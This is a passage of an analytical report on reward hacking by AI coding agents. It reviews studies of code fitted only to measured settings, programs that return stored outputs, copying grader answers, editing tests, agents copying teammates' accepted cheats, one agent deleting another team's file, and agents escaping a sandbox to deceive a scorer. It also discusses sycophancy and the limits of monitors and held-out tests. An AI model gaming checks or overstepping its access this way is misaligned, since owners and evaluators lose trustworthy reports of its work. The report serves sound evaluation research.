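| Error in code that the measured settings never run | 2 | A wrong constant in the arithmetic for a second number system | 36.5 | Wrong output |
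| Overfitting: a method that suits only the measured data | 3 | A bucket-filling routine that relies on evenly spread data | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| Benign: no room left to improve | 2 | A transform already limited by memory speed | 1.40 | 1.01 |

The sumcheck task is a clear example of a fingerprint. A sumcheck round is a step in some cryptographic proofs, and it multiplies together values from d tables. In every measured setting d was 2. In the withheld setting d was 3, and the arithmetic used a different prime field, or number system. In the fourth round, Opus proposed a program with this structure:

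```
read d
if d == 2:
    hand-tuned code with three multiplications per pair of entries
else:
    general loop for any d
```

Its explanation called the first branch "the benchmark case". The loop kept the program, and the run's final version was 8.14 times as fast as the starting program on the measured settings but 0.90 times as fast on the withheld setting. The task description prohibited programs from fixing such values in advance. This program complied because it read d while running and then branched on it.

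When Gallego repeated the run, the new winner ran 5.3 times as fast on the measured settings and 0.89 times as fast on the withheld one, but it had no branch for d = 2. Opus had tuned the arithmetic for the measured number system and left the arithmetic for the other unchanged. The withheld setting differed in both d and the number system, so the original result alone cannot show which difference caused the slowdown. An assessor who wants to find the cause should change one variable at a time.

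Code can be fitted to the measured settings without containing a branch that checks for them. On a task that multiplies binary polynomials, Opus rewrote a shared routine to use a small lookup table. Each thread ran three copies of the routine in the measured settings but fifteen in the withheld one, where the tables no longer fitted in the chip's fastest memory. The program ran at 2.10 times its starting speed in the measured settings and 0.34 times in the withheld one. When Gallego repeated this run, the loop found no improvement.

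Seven of the nine fingerprinted programs ran at 0.88 to 1.01 times the starting speed on the withheld setting. Their users would mostly have missed a promised speedup rather than suffered a large slowdown. Human programmers also write code that is fast only for common cases, and whether these programs count as gaming the score depends on whether anyone needs the other cases to be fast. The two programs that gave wrong output are more worrying because the search score did not reflect their errors.

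The 30% failure rate is also approximate. Even if all the runs were independent, 16 failures in 53 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 44%. A second language model graded 21 programs (the 16 failures and five others) without seeing the first grades. The two graders agreed on the exact cause for 15 of them and on whether the program was gamed or benign for 18. The rate also depends on the pass mark, under which a program whose gain fell from 44 times to 4.8 times still counts as a transfer.

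### When the models know the withheld setting

Three of the cryptographic task descriptions named the withheld setting by mistake. Four winning programs on those tasks had a branch written for that setting, so they passed the held-out test and count among the 37 wins that transferred. In one of the four, Gemini's code checked for the exact three values that identify the withheld hash function. Counting these four as failures would raise the number of wins that failed to transfer from 16 to 20 of 53, or 38%.

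Gallego then reran the three tasks with each model, once with the disclosure and once without. With the disclosure, four of the nine winners had a branch for the withheld setting. Without it, all four branches disappeared, but one new branch appeared because GPT-5.5 included a standard digest size that happened to be the withheld one. GPT-5.5 tuned the code for every size, so the gain at the withheld size was real.

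About as many programs passed with the leak (seven of nine) as without it (eight of nine). Gallego emphasizes GPT-5.5's program for a lattice-cryptography task, which ran at 2.31 times the starting speed on the withheld setting with the leak and 0.68 times without it. But Gemini and Opus did better on the same task without the leak. Gemini's result rose from 0.54 to 2.17, and Opus's went from wrong output to 2.29. With one run in each condition, the drop for GPT-5.5 could be ordinary variation between runs. The experiment does show that models will often write code for a withheld setting if the task description reveals it.

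### Whether selection alone produced the gaming

Some winners fit Gallego's conclusion that selection pressure alone produces gaming. One Opus program for simulating magnets was 4% slower at the two larger measured sizes, but the loop kept it because a gain at the smallest size raised the geometric mean. In the polynomial task, Opus did not mention the withheld mode in its reasoning in any of the ten rounds.

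But the models wrote every special branch, and their inputs showed which settings counted, because the prompt explained the score and the reports covered each measured setting. GPT-5.5 justified one shortcut by writing "since the benchmark sizes are already known". A model given the same prompt and writing just one program might well have added the same branch, but Gallego did not test this.

The results therefore support a weaker claim, that models will sometimes produce narrowly tuned programs without anyone asking for them when they have information about which settings are scored and the loop rewards speed on those settings. Gallego released all the candidates, including the rejected ones, so readers can check whether special branches are more common among the programs the loop kept. If they are equally common among the rejected programs, selection did little to favour them.

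A case from SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, shows the loop's contribution more clearly. SpecBench agents write whole systems from a specification. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them. On one task, the coding agent Codex worked under AIDE's tree search to build a C compiler. It wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later in the same run, it wrote a program that recognized the visible test inputs and returned stored outputs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. AIDE's selection rule chose this program over the genuine compiler, although the model had written both.

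### How far feedback can inflate a score

Gallego also proves a limit on how misleading a score can become. Suppose the verifier uses N settings drawn at random from those that users will need, and a program's result on each lies within a range of width B. Over the whole search, the loop sends the model k bits of feedback. Then, with probability at least 1 − β, no program in the search has a measured average that exceeds its true average by more than

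```
r = B × √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N) )
```

The proof works by counting programs. With k bits of feedback, the search can reach at most 2^(k+1) different programs. For any one program chosen in advance, the chance that N random settings overrate it by more than r is at most e^(−2Nr²/B²), by Hoeffding's inequality. Multiplying this bound by the maximum number of programs and setting the result equal to β gives the formula.

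For ten rounds and three settings, at 95% confidence, r is 1.33B even if the loop reveals only whether it kept each program. That is more than the whole range, so the bound guarantees nothing. Gallego's loop also reported speeds, about 1,920 bits in total, which raises r to 14.9B. Reducing r to 0.1B would take about 530 settings with one bit of feedback per round, or about 67,000 with the detailed reports. Results on the three settings therefore cannot establish how good the program is, and the assessor needs a separate test, although this does not show that a score was inflated.

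A second theorem shows that inflation of roughly this size is possible. It assumes that programs can recognize which of several equally likely groups a setting belongs to, and can do well or badly on each group at will. The search pairs up the groups and, for each pair, compares a neutral program with one that does well on the first group and badly on the second. The result shows which group has more members among the N test settings. The final program does well on the larger group of every pair and badly on the smaller, so its measured score rises while its true average stays the same. With 48 settings and 12 groups, six comparisons can raise the expected score by at least 3 points out of 100, and the increase in simulation was about 14 points.

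The theorem shows that a search could inflate its score in this way, not that a language model will, so Gallego overstates the result by calling it a proof that gaming is inevitable. The experiment, with three fixed settings per task, also falls outside the theorem's conditions. The useful lesson for an assessor is that detailed feedback and few test settings are a bad combination.

### Choosing a held-out test

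A good held-out test uses a setting that a model can't guess. Cryptographic standards use only a handful of moduli, so a model can write a branch for each from general knowledge. Input sizes are harder to guess because there are many more possibilities. Gallego's held-out sizes of 192 and 1,536, which are not powers of two, exposed two fingerprinted programs that had fast code only for particular powers of two.

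Gallego proves a version of this advice too. Suppose a program treats at most L named settings specially, each special case changes its result by at most σ, and no setting has a probability above μ. The expected inflation is then at most

```
2σL × √(μ/N)
```

For 128 named settings, 2,048 test settings and about 100,000 equally likely sizes, that is 0.018σ. A simulated attack on a guessable menu of 128 settings gains about 0.14σ, roughly eight times as much. But this protection works only against programs that name individual settings. A program can still branch on a range, such as all sizes below 10,000, or use a method that suits the measured data. Catching these programs requires a test that changes the data or the conditions in which the code runs, as the bucket-filling and polynomial tasks did.

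The test must also measure whatever the search was improving. All nine fingerprinted programs gave correct results on the withheld setting, so they would have passed a test of correctness alone. Gallego recommends searching the code for branches that compare a setting with a fixed value, which is an easy first step. This check would not have found the lookup table that slowed the polynomial task, or a constant that was wrong by 5 parts in about 8.6 billion.

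Assessors should read the task description for leaks before the search starts. They should not rely on a written ban on special cases, since the sumcheck program complied with one and still gamed its score. Reporting the cause of each failure is more informative than reporting a single failure rate, which counts wrong answers together with programs that had no room to improve.

A held-out test also becomes less reliable if a developer looks at its result, changes the scaffold and runs the search again, because some information about the test has then reached the search, even though the model never saw it. Kramár and colleagues recommend doing this deliberately, using other measures to debug the score between runs. That is a good way to develop a search, but the assessor then needs another test that nobody has used.

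### Gains that appear only on the visible score

In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (ICLR 2026 workshop), Zhao and colleagues had earlier measured how often gains in the score visible to the loop fail to carry over to a held-out test. They ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 in a 100-step tree search, three times for each combination of model, task and loop version. On 43 KernelBench tasks, the loop received the speed of a kernel run by itself, while the held-out test measured how fast complete models trained with that kernel. On ten tasks from ALE-Bench, a set of difficult scheduling, packing and routing problems, the loop received results on some test cases, and the held-out test used the full set.

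The team counted an optimization as reward hacking if it improved the visible result but not the held-out one. By this definition, 73.8% of optimizations on KernelBench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench were reward hacking. These figures include versions of the loop in which the model reviewed its own work. Without self-review, the rates were 78.5% and 44.1%. On KernelBench, they ranged from 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex to 84.0% for Claude.

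This definition of reward hacking is broad. Some kernels exploited the test, for instance by disabling calculations that training needs, but a real improvement can also fail the held-out test. If an operation takes 2% of training time, making it 1.5 times as fast speeds up training by only 0.7%. Timing noise could hide that gain, and the kernel would then count as reward hacking. On ALE-Bench, reward hacking means overfitting to the visible cases. Unlike Gallego, the team did not grade the causes, so 73.8% is best read as the share of visible gains that an owner should not have trusted, and it is weak evidence of how many were exploits.

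The same team later ran SpecBench's compiler tests on a compiler that Claude had built under human supervision with a different test suite. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, so a gap can arise without any search on the visible tests. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, which the suite used to build it had never covered. An assessor can get a baseline for judging the gap by running both sets of tests on a program that no loop selected.

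Zhao and colleagues also found that the problem on KernelBench grew with longer searches, from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. In the abstract, these figures are the percentage of reward hacking. In the results section, they are the gap between success on the visible test and success on the held-out one, so they are not directly comparable with the 73.8%. The team infers that early steps find most of the real gains and later ones increasingly find exploits. That may be right, but the gap also grows when more tasks show a visible gain, even if the share of false gains stays the same. If two-thirds of visible gains were false throughout, a rise in visible gains from 40% to 87% of tasks would produce almost the same figures. Under either explanation, the longer search leaves its owner more false gains to find.

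The self-review ran after some steps. The scaffold showed the model the search history, including code changes and scores, and prompted it to judge whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it answered yes, later prompts included a warning. The score and the selection rule stayed the same, so a flagged program could still be selected. The table shows the share of optimizations classified as reward hacking.

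| When the model reviewed the search | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| At random, after 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| At random, after 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| At random, after 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Self-review can't yet replace a held-out test. Reviewing each new best score gave the lowest rate on KernelBench but the highest on ALE-Bench. Random reviews helped at 15% of steps but not at 10% or 20%, which is hard to explain. The ALE-Bench figures cover only ten tasks, so some of these differences may be chance. A lower rate could also mean that the loop found fewer gains of any kind, so anyone repeating the experiment should count the real gains as well.

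Selecting on a score does not always increase gaming. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a search that rewrites agents' scaffolds and selects among them by a grade. To limit gaming, the designers kept this grade separate from the score the agents work towards within each task. When they applied Zhao and colleagues' method to a subset of KernelBench, which was not used for selection, reward hacking declined from earlier agents to later ones. They could not tell which rewrites caused the decline.

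## Separating the loop's contribution from the model's

When a search loop returns a program that cheats, the model that wrote it may have learned to cheat in training. Developers train models on automatically graded tasks, where a model that fools the check earns the same reward as one that does the work. NIST, the US standards agency, warns evaluators that models may have had chances to learn such tricks during training. On this view, the loop only gives the model an opportunity to use tricks it learned in training, and the remedy is to train the model better.

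Gallego's kernel study can't show whether the habit comes from training or from the loop, because Gallego never had the same models write just one program under the same prompt. The answer matters to an assessor because a test of the bare model has a fair chance of finding a habit that comes from training, but a clean result on that test means much less if the loop produces the habit.

### A test that crosses models with scaffolds

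An assessor can separate the two by running every model under every scaffold, with the same tasks, rules and tools throughout. For a loop that makes 20 attempts, four scaffolds are enough:

1. The model makes one attempt.
2. The model makes 20 attempts without seeing any results, and the code returns the one with the highest score.
3. The model makes 20 attempts and sees the verifier's report after each one, and the code returns an attempt at random.
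4. The model makes 20 attempts and sees the reports, and the code returns the one with the highest score.

Compared with a single attempt, the second scaffold adds only selection and the third adds only feedback. The fourth adds both, as the deployed loop does.

As an invented example, suppose model A cheats in 2% of single attempts and model B in 0.1%. If a cheat always gets the highest score, the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, predicts that selection alone will return a cheat in about 33% of A's 20-attempt runs and 2% of B's. The test might then give these results (also invented):

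| Scaffold | Model A cheats | Model B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2% | 0.1% |
| 20 attempts, best one returned | 33% | 2% |
| 20 attempts with feedback, random one returned | 4% | 0.8% |
| 20 attempts with feedback, best one returned | 56% | 15% |

Without feedback, both models match the prediction, so selection accounts for the whole increase. With feedback, both exceed it, which means the models are adapting to the reports. The random-return runs show that feedback doubles A's cheating rate per attempt and multiplies B's by eight. An assessor who looked only at the deployed loop would wrongly conclude that A adapts more than B, because A exceeds its prediction by 23 points and B by only 13.

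The objection is partly right in this example. A cheats more than B under every scaffold, so the model matters. But the deployed loop narrows the gap between them: A is 20 times as likely as B to cheat in a single attempt, but less than four times as likely in the loop. The loop turns a model that cheats once in 1,000 attempts into a system that cheats in about one run in seven.

A rate below the prediction usually means the score doesn't favour cheating answers, either because honest answers outscore them or because the verifier catches them. It can also come from averaging over tasks with different cheating rates, so the assessor should calculate the prediction separately for each task.

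The single attempts need the most data, because even 300 without a cheat are consistent with a cheating rate of 1%, which would predict cheating in 18% of 20-attempt runs. The deployed loop needs fewer runs. If selection alone predicts cheating in 2% of runs, then about one run in 50 should contain a cheat, and five or more would do so by chance only about 0.3% of the time.

Every run needs the same detector, whose errors matter most where cheating is rare. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, treats the cheating rates from its automated monitor as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. False alarms inflate the measured rate. One false alarm per 200 attempts would make B's single-attempt rate look like 0.6% and raise the prediction for B from 2% to 11%, which could hide most of the adaptation.

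### Different models on the same tasks

Several published studies cover parts of this grid, and those that compare models find very large differences. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of the tracker's tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and averaging each model's rate over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

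The individual rates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1%, for example, has a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Cheating here also includes more than fooling a score. In one case Faisal describes, an agent told to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Neither the imprecision nor the broad definition comes close to explaining a gap of nearly 80 to 1, so models evidently have very different tendencies when doing the same work.

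The tracker compares models, not loops, so it can't show that a scaffold only lets models act on those habits. A low cheating rate also doesn't establish how a model will behave in a search. If a model cheats in 0.8% of attempts, a loop that picks the best of 20 could return a cheat in up to 15% of runs if cheats always scored highest, even if the model didn't adapt to feedback.

A comparison of two related models links the habit more directly to training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) ran 13 models in the same simple loop, where the model calls tools until it finishes or 15 minutes run out. The loop did not choose among attempts or retry after a failure. Every task had an honest solution and at least one shortcut. One task was to extract certain record numbers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 took two calls to find a folder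 containing the grader's data and copy the answers from it.

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and the first stage of training. V3 then learned mainly from worked examples and took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning and took them in 13.9%. Both models ran in the same loop, which never selected among candidate outputs, so the loop can't account for the difference. Their later training also differed in other ways, so Thaman does not attribute the whole gap to reinforcement learning.

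This is the best support for the objection because it shows frequent cheating without search, but it doesn't measure the effect of a search. Two Claude models never cheated on the standard tasks, but with samples of this size, their true rate of cheating could be as high as 1.3%. At that rate, a search of 20 attempts would include cheating in 23% of runs.

### Removing the opportunity

A model's habit of looking up answers raises its score only if the environment contains the answers. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how the coding company Cursor ran models on two benchmarks under a standard and a strict harness. The benchmarks use real bugs that programmers have since fixed, so the fixes are often online or in the project's history. The strict harness removed that history and blocked internet access except to a list of sites that supply software packages.

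On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the drop at the highest setting grew with each version of Opus, from 0.3 points for 4.6 to 4.3 for 4.7 and 9.1 for 4.8. OpenAI's models did not follow this pattern. GPT-5.4 lost 3.8 points and GPT-5.5 lost 3.4.

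These drops don't measure how often a model cheats. Cursor had an AI agent audit 731 runs of Opus 4.8, and the agent judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix. That is about 55% of all tasks, yet the model's score fell only 14 points under the strict harness. In roughly three-quarters of those cases, the model could apparently have fixed the bug without looking up the answer. Opus 4.6 may therefore have looked up fixes more often than its small drop suggests. Some of the drop for other models may come from losing legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation.

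Each model ran under both harnesses, so the test is crossed, but the harnesses differ in what the agent can look up, not in how they choose among attempts. Newer Claude models gained more from the same opportunity to look things up, which fits the objection well.

Even here, the weights explain only part of the behavior. With the same weights, Opus 4.8 lost 3.8 points on SWE-bench Multilingual at its "high" reasoning setting and 9.1 at its maximum, though it lost 5.2 at the lowest setting, so the loss doesn't rise steadily with reasoning effort. Jain also notes that attempts to cheat increased when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. In one run, the environment prompted the search. The agent couldn't reproduce a bug because the installed software was newer than the fix, inferred that somebody had already solved the problem, and went looking for the solution.

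### Changing the prompt, the feedback and the tools

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built programming tasks that models could pass only by cheating. They altered the tests of existing tasks to contradict the written specification, and told the models to follow the specification. For instance, one altered test expected a count of 3 where the correct answer was 2. Some tasks were short, self-contained problems, and others were repairs to real software projects.

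On one set of repair tasks, the average cheating rate rose from 33% to 38% when agents could submit up to ten times instead of once, with a report on the failed tests after each submission. If each of ten independent attempts had a 33% chance of producing a cheat, 98% of runs would have produced one. Only a cheat could pass these tasks, so the shortfall can't be explained by a score that doesn't favour cheats, which would be the usual explanation in the crossed test. It is more likely that some pairs of model and task nearly always produced a cheat and others almost never did, and that the 33% is an average over both. Agents limited to one submission also had feedback, because they had a shell and the test files and could check their work before submitting. The five-point increase is therefore the effect of extra submissions and probably understates the effect of feedback as a whole.

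Other parts of the scaffold made a much bigger difference. On one set of short problems, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases under a loose prompt that asked it to pass all the tests, and in 1% under one that told it to stop and report flawed tests. The request to pass all the tests alone doesn't explain the cheating, because GPT-5 still cheated more than 85% of the time when the loose prompt left it out.

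Cheating also fell when Zhong and colleagues let models end a run by asking for human help. On the repair tasks, GPT-5's rate dropped from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. For GPT-5 and o3, most of the cheating seems to have depended on a loop that kept prompting for another attempt and offered no alternative. However, the option came with new wording in the prompt, which may explain part of the drop.

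On the repair tasks, models also cheated more with a full set of tools than with a simple command line. Zhong and colleagues suspect this is because developers mostly train models with such tools. If they are right, the scaffold triggers a habit learned in training, and it makes little sense to assign separate shares of the cheating to the scaffold and to training. In a crossed test, the scaffold's effect would then be large for some models and small for others.

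A crossed test loses its value if too much else changes between scaffolds. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents 154 hard programming problems, each in a folder with test files that the agents could read and edit. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and Claude Sonnet 4 in Claude Code, their developers' own products, and ran both models in a plain open-source scaffold. But the plain scaffold's test script stopped after three failures instead of one, and GPT-5 had a higher reasoning setting there. The study also used five AI judges to look for cheating in the products and only one in the plain scaffold. The paper warns that the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

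Their results for the products show how much the task matters. On 145 problems with sound tests, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI wrote stored answers into their programs in at most 2.1% of cases. On nine problems whose tests rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules, the same models and scaffolds did so in 44%, 33% and 22% of cases, though that is only four, three and two problems.

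The cheating rate also depends on the definition of cheating. In another 20.7% of the sound problems, Claude Code wrote what the team calls a heuristic solution, such as a program that solves small inputs properly and prints 0 for all large ones. Counting these as cheats would raise its rate about tenfold.

### Longer and harder tasks

Cheating tends to increase with task length, but longer tasks usually differ in other ways too. Thaman linked tasks into chains in which each task used the output of the one before. Shortcuts were rare in chains of one or two tasks but rose sharply at five, to an average of 8.1%. The fifth task was also the first that the agent could not check for itself, because the grader used hidden data. The loss of feedback, rather than the length, may therefore have caused the jump. The sample was also small, with each model running five chains of each length, so 8.1%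 is about five chains out of 65.

In a second comparison, the shortcuts stayed the same but the honest work was harder, with more data and tighter limits. The median honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models took shortcuts more often. The rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Sonnet's increase, taken by itself, could be due to chance.

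Thaman found more cheating on harder tasks, whereas Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks. The two findings are compatible if models cheat more when cheating is easier relative to honest work. An impossible task has no honest solution, so extra difficulty only makes cheating harder. Late in a search, when honest improvements are hard to find, models may cheat more, as they did on Thaman's harder tasks. Neither experiment tested this.

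### Different search rules around the same agents

SpecBench comes closest to the full crossed test. It has three coding agents, three outer loops and 30 tasks, which range from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Two of the loops, Linear and Autoresearch, differ mainly in whether the code picks the best visible score, so comparing the gap between visible and held-out pass rates under each nearly isolates the effect of selection.

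Selection had no consistent effect. With Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 points under all three loops. With Codex, it was largest under Autoresearch, as one would expect if selection caused the gap. With OpenCode, an open-source agent that the team ran with several models, it was largest under AIDE's tree search. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the search rule matters less than the model's capability.

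The typical gap also grew over longer runs under Linear and AIDE but stayed flatter under Autoresearch. Linear never chooses among versions, which suggests that its gap grew because of how models respond to the visible tests. This is evidence against any account that attributes the gap to selection alone, including Gallego's.

However, all three loops let the agent work against the visible tests repeatedly. The study has no single-attempt runs for comparison, so it can show which search rule is worse but not how much looping adds in total. Codex and Claude Code also ran with different models, so a difference between those agents may come from the agent software or from the model.

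Most of the gap between visible and held-out test results did not come from deliberate cheating. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones because its grouping code couldn't use columns produced by a join. Each feature worked alone, but the agent never built what they needed to work together. Outright exploits were rare, but when one appeared, selection could decide the outcome, as when AIDE chose the compiler with stored outputs over the genuine one.

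Weaker models had larger gaps in SpecBench, but in Cursor's results, newer Claude models gained more from looking up answers. The two results measure different failures. A weak model fails held-out tests because it can't build the whole system, while finding a fix in a project's history takes some skill. An assessor therefore can't use a model's general ability to predict how much it will cheat.

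### Changing only what the model sees

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments that kept each model's weights fixed and changed the text around it. The experiments used 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received an ImpossibleBench problem with one wrong test. The instructions told the agent not to treat test inputs specially and to write "ABORT" if it could not complete the task as specified. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' programs. In most experiments, the record labelled a program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise.

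Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In live teams, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. That contrast probably exaggerates the effect, because nobody assigned the agents to those two groups at random. A problem that leads one agent to cheat is likely to lead its teammates to cheat as well. The experiments in which Vaid planted the cheats are better evidence, and the effect was still large:

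| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's 44% is already far above the 7% for agents working alone. Vaid traced a similar difference to one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that a submission counts as accepted if it passes the visible tests. With that sentence and no teammates, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty team record and did not see the sentence. So one line of scaffold text greatly increased cheating before any agent had seen an example.

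Rejecting a cheat only partly prevented other agents from cheating. When the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. When it added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate, 68% still did. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the record cheated.

Vaid offers two explanations, which can both be true. The label may act as permission, and agents often cited it in their written reasoning. The record also gives agents a way to pass the test. Every correct program failed because the test was wrong, so the cheat was the only example of code that passed, regardless of its label.

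A search loop usually shows a model its own earlier programs rather than a teammate's, but the source made only a modest difference to whether agents copied a cheat. All 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when it came from a teammate, and 72 of 84 copied it when it was presented as their own earlier attempt. A keep-the-better loop creates much the same situation as the second case whenever its current best program is a cheat.

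The effect also carried over to new work. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, where the record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. An assessor should therefore check whether a scaffold keeps one conversation running across tasks.

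These results rule out the simplest form of the objection. With the same weights, Luna cheated in 7% of cases in one setting and 96% in another, so a cheating rate measured on the model alone would have been a poor guide to the team's behavior. But the model mattered just as much. Claude Opus 5.5 also saw accepted cheats, but it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. That may not hold for Claude models in general. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

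Vaid measured how models adapt to what a scaffold shows them. The experiments did not measure how much selection would add, because no code in them discarded low-scoring programs or returned the best one. The tasks were also unusual in that none had an honest way to pass. Results varied greatly between problems. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no labels, the share of agents cheating on one problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

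Agents can also create a shared record that no developer planned. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandbox. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Before using the 20-attempt prediction, an assessor should confirm that the attempts can't read one another's output, because even a shared folder may make the prediction much too low.

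## Deciding whether a safety result for the bare model covers the whole system

Testing each model with each scaffold takes thousands of runs, so an assessor will often want to reuse the safety results a developer has published for the bare model. This is reasonable only if the scaffold does not change the property the test measured. Some scaffolds change it substantially, and an average over several models can hide the change.

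Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, compared six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, in 60,112 scored runs. Four benchmarks covered social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe) and refusals, where a model should turn down harmful requests but answer harmless ones that merely sound alarming. Each model answered the questions directly and inside three scaffolds:

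- ReAct, the plain loop described earlier, gives the model a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad for up to five rounds.
- The multi-agent scaffold asks a second copy of the model to criticize the answer as unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false. The first copy may then revise it once.
- Map-reduce has the model split the question into sub-questions, answers each one in a separate call, and combines the answers in a final call.

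Pooled over models and benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers were safe. The figure was 75.1% under ReAct and 75.0% under the multi-agent scaffold, and both drops are within the 2-point margin that Gringras had chosen in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered it to 68.6%, a loss of 7.3 points. Excluding results from Opus, which Gringras used to build much of the test software, the loss is still 5.6 points.

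None of these scaffolds used a score to search for better answers. The critic could prompt one revision, but no code compared two answers and kept the better one. The study therefore tests the effect of wrapping a model in extra calls, and an assessor can't use it to judge the effect of selection pressure.

### What map-reduce removed from the questions

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice. Under map-reduce, the calls that answer the sub-questions never receive the original question, and the model rarely copies the answer options into a sub-question. Gringras logged 150 map-reduce runs and found answer options in 75 of the original questions, but in at most five of the sub-questions at any position. The final call received the options but had to choose among them using notes from calls that had not received them.

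To test whether this caused the loss, Gringras added the options to every sub-question and reran 200 questions on five models. Opus recovered 91% of what it had lost, three other models recovered between 40% and 66%, and Llama recovered nothing. Together, the five models had lost 173 safe answers under map-reduce, and the change restored 103 of them, or about 60%. Some of that recovery may be due to an instruction to consider the options, which was added at the same time. Missing options therefore explain much of the loss, but not all of it.

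The format of a question can matter as much as the scaffold. Gringras also gave five models the same items in multiple-choice and open-ended form. On the sycophancy items, Opus resisted the user's opinion 42% of the time when it chose from options and 75% when it wrote its own answer. GPT-5.2 went only from 57% to 60%, so it looks safer than Opus in the multiple-choice format but less safe in the open-ended one. Part of the gap between formats may come from grading, because an answer key graded one and a language model graded the other. Still, an assessor whose product writes free text should be wary of a multiple-choice safety score, even if the product has little or no scaffold.

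### What the average hides

Scaffold type explained 0.5% of the variance in Gringras's results, and the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. As with the coding agents discussed earlier, a small share of variance doesn't imply a small effect. The differences among the four pooled rates above would alone account for only about 0.4% of the variance, yet map-reduce produced one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions. Benchmark choice explained more of the variance mostly because the benchmarks differ in difficulty. Models answered 91% of the bias questions safely but only 34% of the sycophancy questions, and that gap is irrelevant to whether a given scaffold is safe to deploy.

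The sycophancy results show how much can cancel out. The table gives the percentage of answers that resisted the user's opinion. (Gringras had no usable sycophancy data for Gemini.)

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 |
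| All five | 33.8 | 34.2 | +0.4 |

On the same items, Opus did worse with the scaffold and Llama did better. Their changes differed by 35.6 points, yet the average barely changed. The scaffold also narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 38 points to 16. An assessor who picked Opus because it led the direct test would have chosen the model that ranked third of five with the scaffold.

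Gringras looked for a cause in the sub-questions, some of which repeated the user's politics, values or opinions. Opus's sub-questions did this on half the items, and Opus resisted the user 19% of the time on those items, compared with 46% on the rest. Llama's sub-questions did this on only a quarter of the items. This analysis was exploratory, and the items whose details get repeated may be harder to resist anyway.

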